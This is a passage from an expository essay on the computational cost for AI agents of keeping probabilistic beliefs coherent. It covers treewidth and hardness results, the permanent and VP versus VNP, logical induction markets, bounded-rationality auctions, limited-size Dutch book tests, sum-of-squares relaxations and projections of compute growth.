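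With many clauses, the last claim's table would be too big to write down, since it has a row for every combination of true and false clauses. Adding the clauses one at a time avoids this, using a chain of claims such as "the first two clauses are true" and "the first three clauses are true". A formula with 300 propositions and 1,290 clauses, which is about the hardest ratio of clauses to propositions for random problems, then becomes a network of 2,879 claims whose tables hold fewer than 16,000 numbers in total.

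An agent with these beliefs has a single distribution and doesn't contradict itself until someone asks for the probability of the last claim. If it guesses 0.4 and the formula has no solution, a bettor who knows this can bet against the claim and win 0.4 per unit staked in every world the agent allows. To be sure of avoiding that loss, the agent has to solve the puzzle.

Most beliefs about deliveries aren't like this, but some practical problems are, such as finding a timetable that satisfies everybody's constraints or checking that a chip design has no faults. People want AI systems to work on these problems.

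### Whether anything but low treewidth will do

Exact inference takes little compute when a network has low treewidth. Some other feature of a network might have the same effect, which would let an agent compute exact answers from a large, tangled set of beliefs. Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2012), in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, looked for such a feature. For each treewidth, they took the easiest network shape and asked how long inference takes with the hardest possible tables. Under two assumptions, they proved that the time grows faster than any polynomial in the treewidth, even if every claim is yes/no.

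The proof uses the fact that one network can simulate another. Filling the table between two claims with ones removes the link between them, and a table that forces two claims to agree merges them into one. These two changes let a large enough grid simulate any planar network, meaning one that can be drawn without crossing lines. Any network of high enough treewidth can in turn simulate a large grid. A fast method for any family of high-treewidth networks would therefore also give a fast method for every planar network, where inference is NP-hard.

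One assumption is that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, even if a different program can be used for each input size. The other is that a network's treewidth needn't be enormous to guarantee that it can imitate a grid of a given size. Robertson and Seymour had proved only that some finite treewidth is enough. Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy have since proved the second assumption, so only the first remains.

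Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag reached a sharper conclusion in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* by turning constraint puzzles into networks, much as in the 3-SAT example. If the final "and" were a single claim with arrows from every constraint, it would tie all the constraints together and make the treewidth very large, even for a simple puzzle. They instead attached a series of small "and" claims along the puzzle's own structure, so the network's treewidth is at most three more than the puzzle's. They concluded that any general method for exact inference must take time exponential in the treewidth, apart from a logarithmic factor in the exponent.

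That conclusion no longer follows, because it relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows like *c*ⁿ for some *c* greater than 1. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of propositions. The method also counts the solutions, so it does exact inference on networks like the one above. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' more precise estimates used the same hypothesis and have lost their support too, but their main result doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

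So far the refutation makes no difference to what anyone can compute. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every combination on inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with nearly 40,000 digits. Still, many researchers had treated the hypothesis as safe, so its failure is a reason to hold the remaining assumption a little less firmly.

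Some evidence of hardness is also stated without the hypothesis. In *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*, Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022) defined classes of problems by how their difficulty grows with features such as the number of variables, and proved that inference is among the hardest problems in these classes.

These results allow the probabilities in a network to be anything, but particular probabilities can make even a densely connected network easy. *The Sum-Product Theorem* (2016) proves that some functions without bounded treewidth can be summed in linear time. For example, suppose a delivery is late if at least 10 of 30 independent roads are closed. The table for "late" has 2³⁰ rows, about a billion, and it links all the roads to each other, so the treewidth is 30. But the agent only needs to know how many roads are closed, so it can go through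 them one at a time and update the probability of each possible count, which takes about 500 steps. An agent that looks for regularities like this can handle networks with much higher treewidth than it otherwise could.

### Sums over matchings

The results on treewidth all rely on an unproven assumption about NP-hard problems. A theorem from November 2026 requires no unproven assumptions, but it covers a narrower class of methods.

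Suppose an agent has two photographs of the same road, taken a minute apart, with three cars in each. It wants to know whether car 1 in the earlier picture is car A in the later one. For every pair it has a number saying how well the two cars match:

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Car 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Car 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Looking only at the top row, the agent would give car A a probability of 4/6, or 0.67. But each car in the earlier picture must match a different car in the later one, so the other rows matter too. There are six ways to match all three cars. The weight of each is the product of its three numbers, and the six weights add up to 49. The two matchings that pair car 1 with car A have a total weight of 4 × (3 × 2 + 2 × 2) = 40. If all the matchings were equally likely beforehand, the exact probability that car 1 is car A is 40/49, or 0.82.

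The total of 49 is the permanent of the table. Each way of picking one number from every row, without using any column twice, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of all these products. With 20 cars there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to pick the numbers. The best known methods take roughly 2ⁿ steps for an *n* × *n* table, which is far fewer but still exponential.

The determinant is the same sum as the permanent, but with a minus sign in front of half the products. For the table with rows 1, 2, 3, then 4, 5, 6, then 7, 8, 9, the determinant is 0 and the permanent is 450 (Gil, 2026, *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*). The signs make the determinant much easier to compute. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so a few rounds of subtraction can reduce a big table to a simple one. This doesn't work for the permanent, because the same step can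 change its value.

In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. His conjecture concerns arithmetic circuits, which are fixed sequences of additions and multiplications that start from the matrix's entries and some constants. The constants can be negative, so circuits can also subtract. Roughly, VP is the class of expressions that circuits of polynomial size can compute. VNP is the class of expressions formed by summing a member of VP over all 0/1 settings of some of its variables. *The Algebraic Cost of a Boolean Sum* (2025) recounts Valiant's proof that the determinant is in VP and that the permanent is among the hardest members of VNP, meaning that if the permanent had polynomial-size circuits, everything in VNP would too.

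Exact inference is a sum of this type, with one product of table entries for each possible world, and it includes the permanent as a special case. For the agent with the photographs, the network can have one yes/no claim for each possible pair of cars, plus small tables that enforce the rule that each car matches exactly one other. Summing the products over all the worlds of that network gives the permanent. A small circuit that did exact inference on all such networks would therefore also compute the permanent.

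On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP and VNP are different, found by AI systems and checked in the proof language Lean. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof gives the stronger bound. It shows that a circuit for the permanent needs a size of at least

exp(*c* × (log *n*)^(4/3)) = *n*^(*c* × (log *n*)^(1/3))

for some constant *c*, while OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, because the exponent on *n* keeps rising. The proofs cover every number system except those in which adding and subtracting are the same operation, where the permanent and the determinant coincide.

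The exponent rises very slowly, though. If *c* were 1, the lower bound for a table with 300 rows would be about 26,000 operations, which is fewer than the table's 90,000 entries. The best known methods need about 10⁹⁰. So the theorem establishes that the running time is not polynomial, but it gives only a very weak lower bound at realistic sizes.

Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved a much stronger limit in 1982 for methods that add and multiply but never subtract. Such methods need a number of multiplications that grows about as fast as 2ⁿ to compute the permanent. Working through a network one claim at a time, as in the delivery example, is a method of this kind. The new theorem also limits methods that do subtract, which matters because subtraction makes the determinant easy to compute.

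The theorem is also limited to circuits that do arithmetic on whole numbers, whereas computers can also work on individual bits. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that an arithmetic circuit has to produce the right formula whatever numbers go in, while an ordinary program can look for shortcuts in the particular strings of 0s and 1s it receives. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether NP-hard problems have fast algorithms on ordinary computers. Aaronson had put the probability that P doesn't equal NP at 97%. He lowered it to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved and raised it to 96% after this result.

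It also covers only exact answers. An agent deciding whether to follow car A will usually make the same choice whether the probability is 0.82 or 0.81, and fast randomized methods can approximate the permanent of any table without negative numbers. But Kwisthout (2016) notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that, for networks in general, exact answers and approximation by sampling are both intractable.

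### Beliefs about arithmetic

All the difficulties so far concern how much compute an agent needs. If its beliefs include claims about arithmetic, no amount is enough.

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, consider assigning a probability to every sentence in a formal theory such as Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. To be coherent, the assignment must give probability 1 to every theorem, and if two sentences can't both be true, the probability that one or the other holds must be the sum of their probabilities. The theory can describe computer programs and prove the output of any program that finishes, so a coherent agent must be certain of all those outputs, even for programs that would take a billion years to run.

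No program can calculate probabilities like that. Suppose one could, and call it *P*. Then somebody could write another program, *D*, that does the following:

1. It uses *P* to calculate the probability of the sentence "*D* outputs 1". (A standard trick lets a program refer to its own code.)
2. If the probability is above one half, it outputs 0. Otherwise it outputs 1.

*P* is incoherent whatever probability it gives the sentence. If *P* gives it a probability above one half, *D* outputs 0. The theory can prove this, so a coherent *P* would have given the sentence probability 0. If *P* gives it one half or less, *D* outputs 1, and a coherent *P* would have given it probability 1.

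This is the strongest case for the view because it doesn't rely on unproved assumptions, worst-case inputs or a particular type of circuit. It also applies to things AI systems do every day. An AI system that writes software has beliefs about computations, such as whether a program will finish, whether it will crash, and whether two versions always give the same result.

Full coherence would also be an odd goal for such a system. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner trying to predict which of two programs will be faster on some data without running both. The reasoner needs to be uncertain about the answer, but a coherent distribution can't express uncertainty about a program's output, since it represents what a reasoner would know after thinking forever. An agent deciding whether a check for contradictions is worth the compute is in the same position, because the result of the check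 is also the output of a program.

The usual reply is that nobody needs full coherence. An agent only has to give sensible probabilities to the claims it acts on, and the sentence about *D* was contrived to cause trouble. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that full coherence is impossible and ask instead for a sequence of estimates that become coherent in the limit. An agent could meet that standard while giving silly answers about each program until it finished running it, so they also require the estimates to reflect certain patterns that a fast program can find. For example, if a fast program can list pairs of provably equivalent sentences, the probabilities in each pair must get closer and closer together further down the list, even if the proofs are far too long to find.

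They give a method that satisfies this condition, so the weaker goal is at least computable. The condition limits how many rounds of improvement the agent needs before it notices a pattern, but a single round can take exponential time or longer. Garrabrant and others later developed the idea into logical induction, which judges a reasoner by which opponents can exploit it.

The reply seems right, and many people who hold this view would accept it, but it concedes that some contradictions will always remain. The dispute is then about how many of them are harmless, and an agent can't always tell in advance which ones are. The sentence about *D* looks harmless, but an agent that takes bets on it at its own price loses at least half the stake to anyone who runs *D*, which takes only slightly more compute than the agent used to set the price.

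## The view that only coherence against a limited opponent matters

The sentence about *D* is easy to exploit because anyone can work out what *D* does. Most contradictions are harder to find. The agent that gave "every clause is true" a probability of 0.4 loses for certain only to a bettor who knows that the formula has no solution, and for a hard formula with 300 propositions there may be no such bettor. People who hold the third view conclude from cases like this that an agent needs to remove only the contradictions that a realistic opponent could find.

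The idea began as an objection to Dutch book arguments. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that de Finetti's bookie can win just by knowing one logical fact that the agent doesn't, so only an agent that knows every logical fact is safe. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If the digit is a 7, this is provable, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a coherent agent must be as sure of the digit as of the sum.

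Ian Hacking had already suggested in 1967 that an agent need only respect the implications it has proved. That removes the absurdity but leaves open what probability the agent should give the digit before a proof is found. Eells found flaws in Hacking's solution, but both wanted a weaker Dutch book test that a reasoner with limited time could pass.

### Looking coherent to a weaker observer

In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky limits his claim to incoherence that people can predict. He accepts that any real agent will sometimes contradict itself. Suppose *B* is a lemma that makes a theorem *A* much easier to prove. An agent might give *A* a probability of 40%, then give "*A* and *B*" 70% two minutes later, because the mention of *B* suggested a proof. Two claims can't be more probable together than either is alone. The agent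 never held both probabilities at once, but an observer who writes down its answers will see the conflict.

Yudkowsky claims that people won't be able to predict any large violation like this. If people can predict it, a more capable agent can too, and if it does enough damage to matter to people, removing it is worth the agent's compute. He allows for some exceptions. A contradiction might do no damage, the training process might overlook one kind of incoherence that the agent also leaves alone, or a system might be powerful only because it runs fixed algorithms on a great deal of compute, with no way to improve itself.

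On this view, coherence is relative to an observer. A new AI system could have more contradictions than the one before it, because it has more beliefs, and still look more coherent to people, because its contradictions are harder to find. The weak step in the argument is the assumption that an agent will have removed the contradictions it could remove, since people can spend a month looking for a flaw in an answer that took the agent a second.

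### A market in sentences

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and their colleagues replaced the human observer with a precisely defined class of opponents. They treat an agent's beliefs as prices in a market that runs for ever:

1. Each day the agent posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price is the agent's probability.
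2. A slow process publishes theorems. On day *n*, for example, it might publish every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters.
3. Traders buy and sell shares at the posted prices. A trader is a program, and the time it has to prepare its orders for day *n* grows only polynomially with *n*.

A trader's cash and shares have a total value in each world that the published theorems don't yet rule out. The trader exploits the agent if, over time, these values never fall below some fixed floor but have no upper limit. If no polynomial-time trader exploits the agent, the agent is a logical inductor.

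Suppose an agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof comes out on day 10, the trader has never had more than $4.50 at risk. By day 1,000 the trader has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000, and it gains another 50 cents every day.

A trader can also win without knowing whether any particular sentence is true. Let *A* and *B* be two sentences that nobody can ever prove or refute, priced at 20 and 30 cents. A trader buys ten shares of each, for $5 in total. When the process publishes "*A* or *B*", the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

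This test is stricter than the Dutch book test in one respect, because the trader may take a limited risk instead of having to win for certain. It is much more lenient in another, because the agent can lose any finite amount, even a million dollars, and still pass.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can pass the test. Their algorithm combines the traders into one mixture and sets each day's prices so that the mixture gains almost nothing.

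Suppose the mixture contains two traders interested in the same sentence. At a price of *p*, an optimistic trader orders 0.9 − *p* shares and a pessimistic trader orders 0.3 − *p*, where a negative order is a sale. The optimist has a weight of 1/2 in the mixture and the pessimist 1/4. Their orders cancel when

½(0.9 − *p*) + ¼(0.3 − *p*) = 0, so *p* = 0.70.

At 70 cents the optimist buys a tenth of a share and the pessimist sells a tenth. The agent only passes that tenth from the pessimist to the optimist, so it can't lose money. If the mixture would buy at every price, the agent sets the price at $1, where buyers can't make a profit.

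The algorithm also shrinks each trader's orders so that the trader can't lose more than its budget in any world not yet ruled out. If sentences like this one keep turning out to be true, the pessimist uses up its budget and its orders shrink, which moves the price towards 90 cents.

There are infinitely many polynomial-time traders, but a program can list them. On day *n* the mixture contains the first *n* traders on the list, each in many copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The copy of trader *k* with budget *b* has the weight 2^(−*k*−*b*), so the most that all the copies can ever lose together is

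Σₖ Σ_b *b* × 2^(−*k*−*b*) = $2.

If a single trader on the list could gain without limit, the whole mixture would too, because the others can reduce its gains by at most $2. But the agent sets its prices so that the mixture gains at most 2^(−*n*) dollars on day *n*, or at most $1 in total. So no trader on the list can gain without limit.

The proof depends on finding stable prices, at which the orders cancel. No price would be stable if a trader bought the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any other. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require every trader's orders to change smoothly as prices change, which guarantees that stable prices exist.

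### What a logical inductor learns, and when

This weak test has strong consequences. In the limit, a logical inductor's prices form a coherent set of probabilities. More usefully, the inductor learns patterns before it can check them. If a polynomial-time program can list a series of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1, however long its proof is. Otherwise a trader could buy one share whenever the price was below, say, 95 cents, wait for the proof, and start again. It would gain at least 5 cents each time and never have more than $1 at risk.

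For example, suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no general proof of this exists. Being certain about input *n* may require running the program, which could take billions of days. A logical inductor still learns to be nearly certain by day *n* that the output on input *n* is 0, 1 or 2. If nobody can predict the distant digits of π efficiently, it also learns to give "the *n*th digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%, an answer that Hacking's rule couldn't provide.

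Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of a theorem. Such a program could be used to decide which sentences are theorems, which is impossible for any theory that can describe computer programs. To test a sentence, you would search for a proof while also checking whether its price is ever lower than a theorem's price could be after the calculated time. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence does not converge to $1.

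The algorithm also has what its inventors call "abysmal runtime". It finds prices by trying possible price lists one at a time and checking each against every combination of true and false for the sentences involved. If the day's orders involve 300 sentences, that is about 10⁹⁰ combinations again. Limiting the opponent makes it possible to pass the test, but this algorithm still needs an impractical amount of computation to do so. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a particular task.

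A logical inductor also can't direct its computation toward the contradictions that matter more, so it doesn't help with the cost ratio. But the computing power of its opponents can be adjusted. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a market of linear-time traders would work the same way, with a faster algorithm and a "dumber" inductor.

### From prices to choices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to decisions. An agent faces a series of choices, each of which gives a reward between 0 and 1, and it estimates each reward before receiving it. The agent's rivals are hypotheses, which are programs that output a recommended option and a promised reward for it.

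The agent must meet two conditions. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent estimates, the agent must have followed its recommendations often enough to show that the rewards fall short of those predictions, by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent can take either a known amount *x* or a reward equal to some remote binary digit of π. Standard decision theory gives it no guidance except to calculate the digit. The hypothesis "take *x* and expect *x*" always yields the reward it predicts, so the agent can't keep rejecting it and must come to expect at least *x*. If the digits are unpredictable, the hypothesis "take the digit and expect 0.499" yields slightly more on average than it predicts, so the agent must also come to expect at least 0.499. The same argument with 0.4999 and so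 on raises this to one half. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn these amounts, which it can do only by taking the digit when *x* is below one half and the known amount when *x* is above.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward. A small allowance each round lets hypotheses that have lost all their wealth bid again later.

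If some option guarantees a reward of at least *L* in every round, and the hypotheses can identify it quickly, the agent learns to earn at least *L* on average. A money pump might therefore work on the agent for a while, but not forever. The same result covers losses that involve no opponent, such as the hospital administrator's, if the administrator gets feedback on many similar decisions.

The theorem on compute is less encouraging than it first looks, because its guarantees hold only in the limit. It shows that an agent covering every hypothesis computable within some time bound must exceed that bound, but only by a factor that can grow as slowly as you like. However, an agent that takes up new hypotheses very slowly will probably also be slow to discover the good ones. An agent can also pass Oesterheld and colleagues' current test without becoming coherent, even in the limit. They leave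 open whether a stronger version of the test would make the agent's estimates fit together.

### Bets on at most *k* claims

A finite version of the same view limits the size of the opponent's bets instead of its running time. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) defines a series of trader classes. Traders in class *k* can combine at most *k* claims in one bet, and a standard rule of logic has to connect the claims. The agent's exploitability at level *k* is its guaranteed loss when only these traders bet against it.

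At *k* = 2 a trader can bet on a claim and its negation. One example is the forecaster who gave rain a 70% chance and no rain 50%. A trader sells half a ticket on each for 0.60 in total and pays out 0.50 whatever the weather does. The gain is 0.10, or in general

|*q*(claim) + *q*(negation) − 1| / 2.

At *k* = 3 a trader can bet on two claims and their conjunction. Suppose the forecaster gives rain 0.7, a late delivery 0.6, and both together 0.2. No two of these probabilities conflict, so the traders in class 2 find nothing. But rain and a late delivery must overlap at least 30% of the time, because 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3. A trader buys a third of a ticket on "both" and sells a third of a ticket on each of the others, which brings in 0.367 altogether:

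| | Both | Rain only | Late delivery only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received when placing the bets | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| Collected on "both" | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paid out on rain and late delivery | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Trader's profit | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.367 |

Some contradictions stay hidden until *k* is much larger. Suppose the bar now has 100 regulars, and at most one of them is ever missing, but each claims to come on only 90% of nights. Any ten of these claims fit together, since ten people could take turns being the one who is missing. Eleven can't. If bettors may combine any *k* of the claims, they can be sure of winning 0.1 − 1/*k* per unit staked once *k* is more than 10:

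| Claims in one bet | Guaranteed gain per unit staked |
|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 0 |
| 11 | 0.009 |
| 20 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.09 |

Dragonevskiy proves that checking exploitability at any fixed *k* takes polynomial time. The checker goes through every group of *k* claims and solves a linear program with at most 2ᵏ columns for each. The work still rises steeply with *k*. Among 1,000 claims there are about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, but 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten. The full problem, checking every claim at once, is NP-complete.

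The proof assumes that the checker knows which combinations of truth values are possible within each group. These are obvious for a claim and its negation. But in the puzzle network, "every clause is true" is a single claim, and a bettor could win with that claim alone. The hard part is knowing that it is false. Limiting the size of bets therefore keeps checking easy only if the opponents are also limited to logical relations they can recognize quickly, which is why each bet is tied to a rule of logic.

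Small bets can also exploit incoherence that would otherwise take larger bets, if the agent answers more questions. Suppose an agent gives each of four ranges of stock return a probability of 0.3, so the total is 1.2. No three of them add up to more than 1, so traders who can combine only three claims can't win. Now ask the agent for the probability that the return falls in one of the top two ranges. To be consistent with the 0.6 it gives the bottom two, it has to answer 0.4. To be consistent with the 0.6 it gives the top two, it has to give the negation 0.4. Those answers add up to 0.8, and a trader in class 2 wins 0.10. In their earlier paper on inductive coherence, Garrabrant and colleagues use the same trick to show that getting three-way splits right in the limit is enough to get splits of any size right. An agent that answers many questions about combinations of its beliefs is therefore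 easier to exploit with small bets. Checking full coherence this way can still be hard, because the number of combinations to ask about can grow exponentially.

### Beliefs that no small test can fault

The coherent sets of probabilities fill a solid region that can have an enormous number of sides. Checking only groups of *k* claims keeps some of the sides and ignores the others, which leaves a larger, simpler region around the true one. Computer scientists call this a local relaxation. Dragonevskiy shows that an agent is safe from every trader in class *k* if and only if its probabilities lie in such a region. As *k* rises, the region shrinks towards the true one.

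A more powerful relaxation uses the fact that a square is never negative. Take the agent that was certain that any two of three yes/no claims have opposite answers. Write *x*, *y* and *z* for the answers, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. The product of any two answers is always −1, so the average of (*x* + *y* + *z*)² should be

1 + 1 + 1 + 2 × (−1 − 1 − 1) = −3.

No average of squares can be negative, so the beliefs are incoherent. *Sum-of-Squares Proofs and the Quest toward Optimal Algorithms* (Barak and Steurer, 2014) surveys arguments of this type. The degree of an argument is the highest power it uses, which is 2 here. For any fixed degree *d*, the number of terms needed to write down an argument in *n* variables is polynomial in *n*, with an exponent proportional to *d*.

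Some incoherent beliefs pass every test up to a given degree. Suppose an agent thinks that each pair of three yes-or-no questions has a 75% chance of having opposite answers. If the answers are coded as +1 and −1, the product of each pair averages −0.5 and the square of the sum averages exactly 0, which passes because a square's average only has to be nonnegative. The square of every other weighted sum passes too. But at most two of the three pairs can differ, so the three chances can't all be above two thirds. The agent's beliefs form a pseudo-distribution, a set of averages that passes the same low-degree tests as a real probability distribution. A bettor who knows this can sell the agent a third of a ticket on each pair differing and win at least 0.083.

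Pseudo-distributions are also practical to find. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) explains that an algorithm can search for one that satisfies a list of constraints by semidefinite programming, a relative of linear programming. This fits the third view, because a pseudo-distribution gives an agent with limited compute something definite to aim for. Barak and Steurer explain that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, a simple method of this kind gives the best estimates that any efficient algorithm can give for a large class of problems. On those problems, efficient opponents couldn't in general prove tighter limits than the agent's own method does. But Barak and Steurer also describe how arguments of higher degree might refute the conjecture.

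### Who is betting?

Passing a test against one class of traders is little evidence that an agent would pass against the next class up. The agent with the 100 regulars loses nothing to any trader who combines ten claims, but it loses 9% of the stake to one who combines them all. Choosing *k* means guessing who the agent will meet, and its opponents may include other AI systems that also gain compute.

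Even a weak opponent can exploit the agent if it uses bets that the class leaves out. Dragonevskiy tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, with bets within a single question format, and the median guaranteed gain was 0.0001 per unit staked. When a trader could bet on the same claim in two formats, a yes/no question in Russian and a true/false question in English, the gain averaged 0.064 and was above 0.25 for 13% of the claims. A mean isn't directly comparable with a median, and the low median doesn't show that the model did worse on bets involving negations. Still, a trader only needs to know both languages to place the cross-format bets.

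The smoothness rule in logical induction has a similar gap. If a new sentence each day states that its own price is below 50 cents, a logical inductor's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents. Traders whose orders must change smoothly with the price can't profit from this. An outsider who reads the exact price can buy at 49.99 cents or sell at 50.01, making about 50 cents on each $1 contract every day with hardly any computation.

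Some problems are also much easier to set than to solve. Suppose somebody multiplies two secret 300-digit primes, shows an agent the product, and asks for the probability that the smaller prime ends in 3. Primes of this size end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often, so 0.25 is a sensible answer. The questioner knows the primes, so they can buy a ticket that pays 1 if the smaller prime ends in 3 when it does, and sell one when it doesn't, winning at least 0.25 each time. A logical inductor would eventually learn how any fixed program chooses primes, but a person who picks new ones each time isn't a fixed program. Polynomial-time traders are a realistic model of the agent's opponents only if those opponents have no secrets of this kind.

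The agent's best defense is probably to turn down some bets by quoting a range of probabilities, buying only at the lower end and selling only at the upper. Dragonevskiy restates a 1991 theorem by Peter Walley that nobody can force a sure loss on such an agent if and only if a single probability distribution fits inside all its ranges. If the three friends at the bar had each said "55 to 70%" instead of 60%, the distribution with 66.7% for each would fit, and the Dutch book would fail. For the secret prime, the range could be 0 to 100%.

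An agent that uses wide probability ranges misses opportunities, though, and an agent that acts in the world can't always decline to commit. Single probabilities can be just as uninformative. An agent that assigns 50% to every claim and its negation passes every negation test but is useless as a forecaster.

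## Whether compute grows faster than the work of checking

An agent that has to give definite, useful probabilities must use compute to keep them consistent, and it will probably have more compute each year. Whether that makes coherence feasible depends on how quickly compute grows compared with the work of checking, and part of this comparison is simple arithmetic.

### What a year of growth buys

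The research group Epoch AI tracks the supply of AI chips. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year. The chips' raw computing power grew only 2.6 times over the same period. Capacity can grow faster than raw computing power because a new chip can speed up a running model by much more than its raw speed suggests (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

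Sales data give a more cautious figure. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, find that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth shows some signs of slowing further, but Epoch AI notes that these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. If sales keep growing at this rate, the total stock of computing power will eventually grow at the same rate.

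Suppose an agent's compute grows at one of these rates and the agent always uses the same share for checking. If it checks every pair of claims, the work grows with the square of the number of claims, so 4.6 times the compute covers √4.6 ≈ 2.1 times as many claims. If it checks every triple, the work grows with the cube, so the same compute covers ∛4.6 ≈ 1.7 times as many. If it checks every combination of true and false, each new yes/no claim doubles the work, so the extra compute covers only log₂ 4.6 ≈ 2.2 more claims. Adding 1 to the treewidth also doubles the work of exact inference, so the extra compute allows the treewidth to rise by only about 2.2.

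| What the agent checks | One year at 4.6× | One year at 2.5× | Ten years at 4.6× | Ten years at 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A network of fixed treewidth | 4.6 times the claims | 2.5 times | 4.2 million times | 9,500 times |
| Every pair | 2.1 times | 1.6 times | 2,060 times | 98 times |
| Every triple | 1.7 times | 1.4 times | 162 times | 21 times |
| Every group of ten | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | 4.6 times | 2.5 times |
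| Every combination | 2.2 more claims | 1.3 more | 22 more | 13 more |

An agent that can check every combination of 30 claims today could do the same for 52 after ten years of compute growth at the faster rate. Reaching 300 would take more than 120 years at that rate. An agent that checks only pairs could go from 1,000 claims to about two million in the first ten years.

The table is for a single agent whose compute grows as fast as the world's. Companies can also use new chips to run more agents, in which case each agent's compute grows more slowly.

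### How fast the beliefs grow

Nobody counts an agent's beliefs, but it is possible to work out how fast they may grow before checking falls behind. Suppose the number of claims grows as compute to the power *a*, and the work of checking *n* claims grows as *n* to the power *k*. The work then grows as compute to the power *a* × *k*, so checking keeps up as long as

*a* × *k* ≤ 1.

An agent that learns at a steady pace passes this test. Suppose it adds 1,000 claims a day to its stored memory. After a year it has 365,000 claims, and comparing each day's new claims with all the old ones takes about 365 million comparisons. After two years this doubles to 730 million, while compute has grown by a factor of at least 2.5. Comparing each new claim with every pair of old ones takes four times as much work after two years as after one. That exceeds the slower rate of compute growth, but over the third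 year the work grows only by a factor of 2.25. With steady learning, the work grows polynomially with time for any fixed group size, so exponentially growing compute eventually overtakes it.

But an agent with more compute may well use it to read more. If its claims grow in proportion to its compute, *a* is 1, and even checking every pair of claims takes work that grows faster than the compute. With 4.6 times the compute, the agent would have 4.6 times as many claims and 21 times as many pairs to check. Only a method whose work grows no faster than the number of claims, such as inference at a fixed treewidth, would keep up.

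The available figures on AI use look more like the second case. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) has been growing by around ten times a year, both at Google and across all providers. Using an earlier method than Li's, it estimates that the capacity to run a model of fixed size has been growing 3.4 times a year. Demand can't outgrow supply for long, though smaller and more efficient models may fill some of the gap. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (2026) reports even faster growth inside one company, estimated from what the researchers' usage would have cost at public prices. Twelve monthly doublings would be a 4,096-fold increase in a year, so this can't last either.

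Tokens are a poor measure of linked beliefs, though. Ten separate conversations of the same length need only ten times the checking of one, provided that nothing connects them. The length of a conversation matters more, because the claims inside it are likely to bear on each other. Epoch AI uses 8,000 tokens of input as a typical general request, and 25,000 or 128,000 for agents. If one token in a hundred starts a new claim, which is only a guess, the numbers are:

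| Tokens read | Claims | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 80 | 3,160 | 82,160 |
| 25,000 | 250 | 31,125 | 2.6 million |
| 128,000 | 1,280 | 818,560 | 349 million |

The longest request has 259 times as many pairs as the shortest, and about 4,200 times as many triples. If compute grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, it would take 3.6 years to match the increase in pairs and 5.5 years to match the increase in triples.

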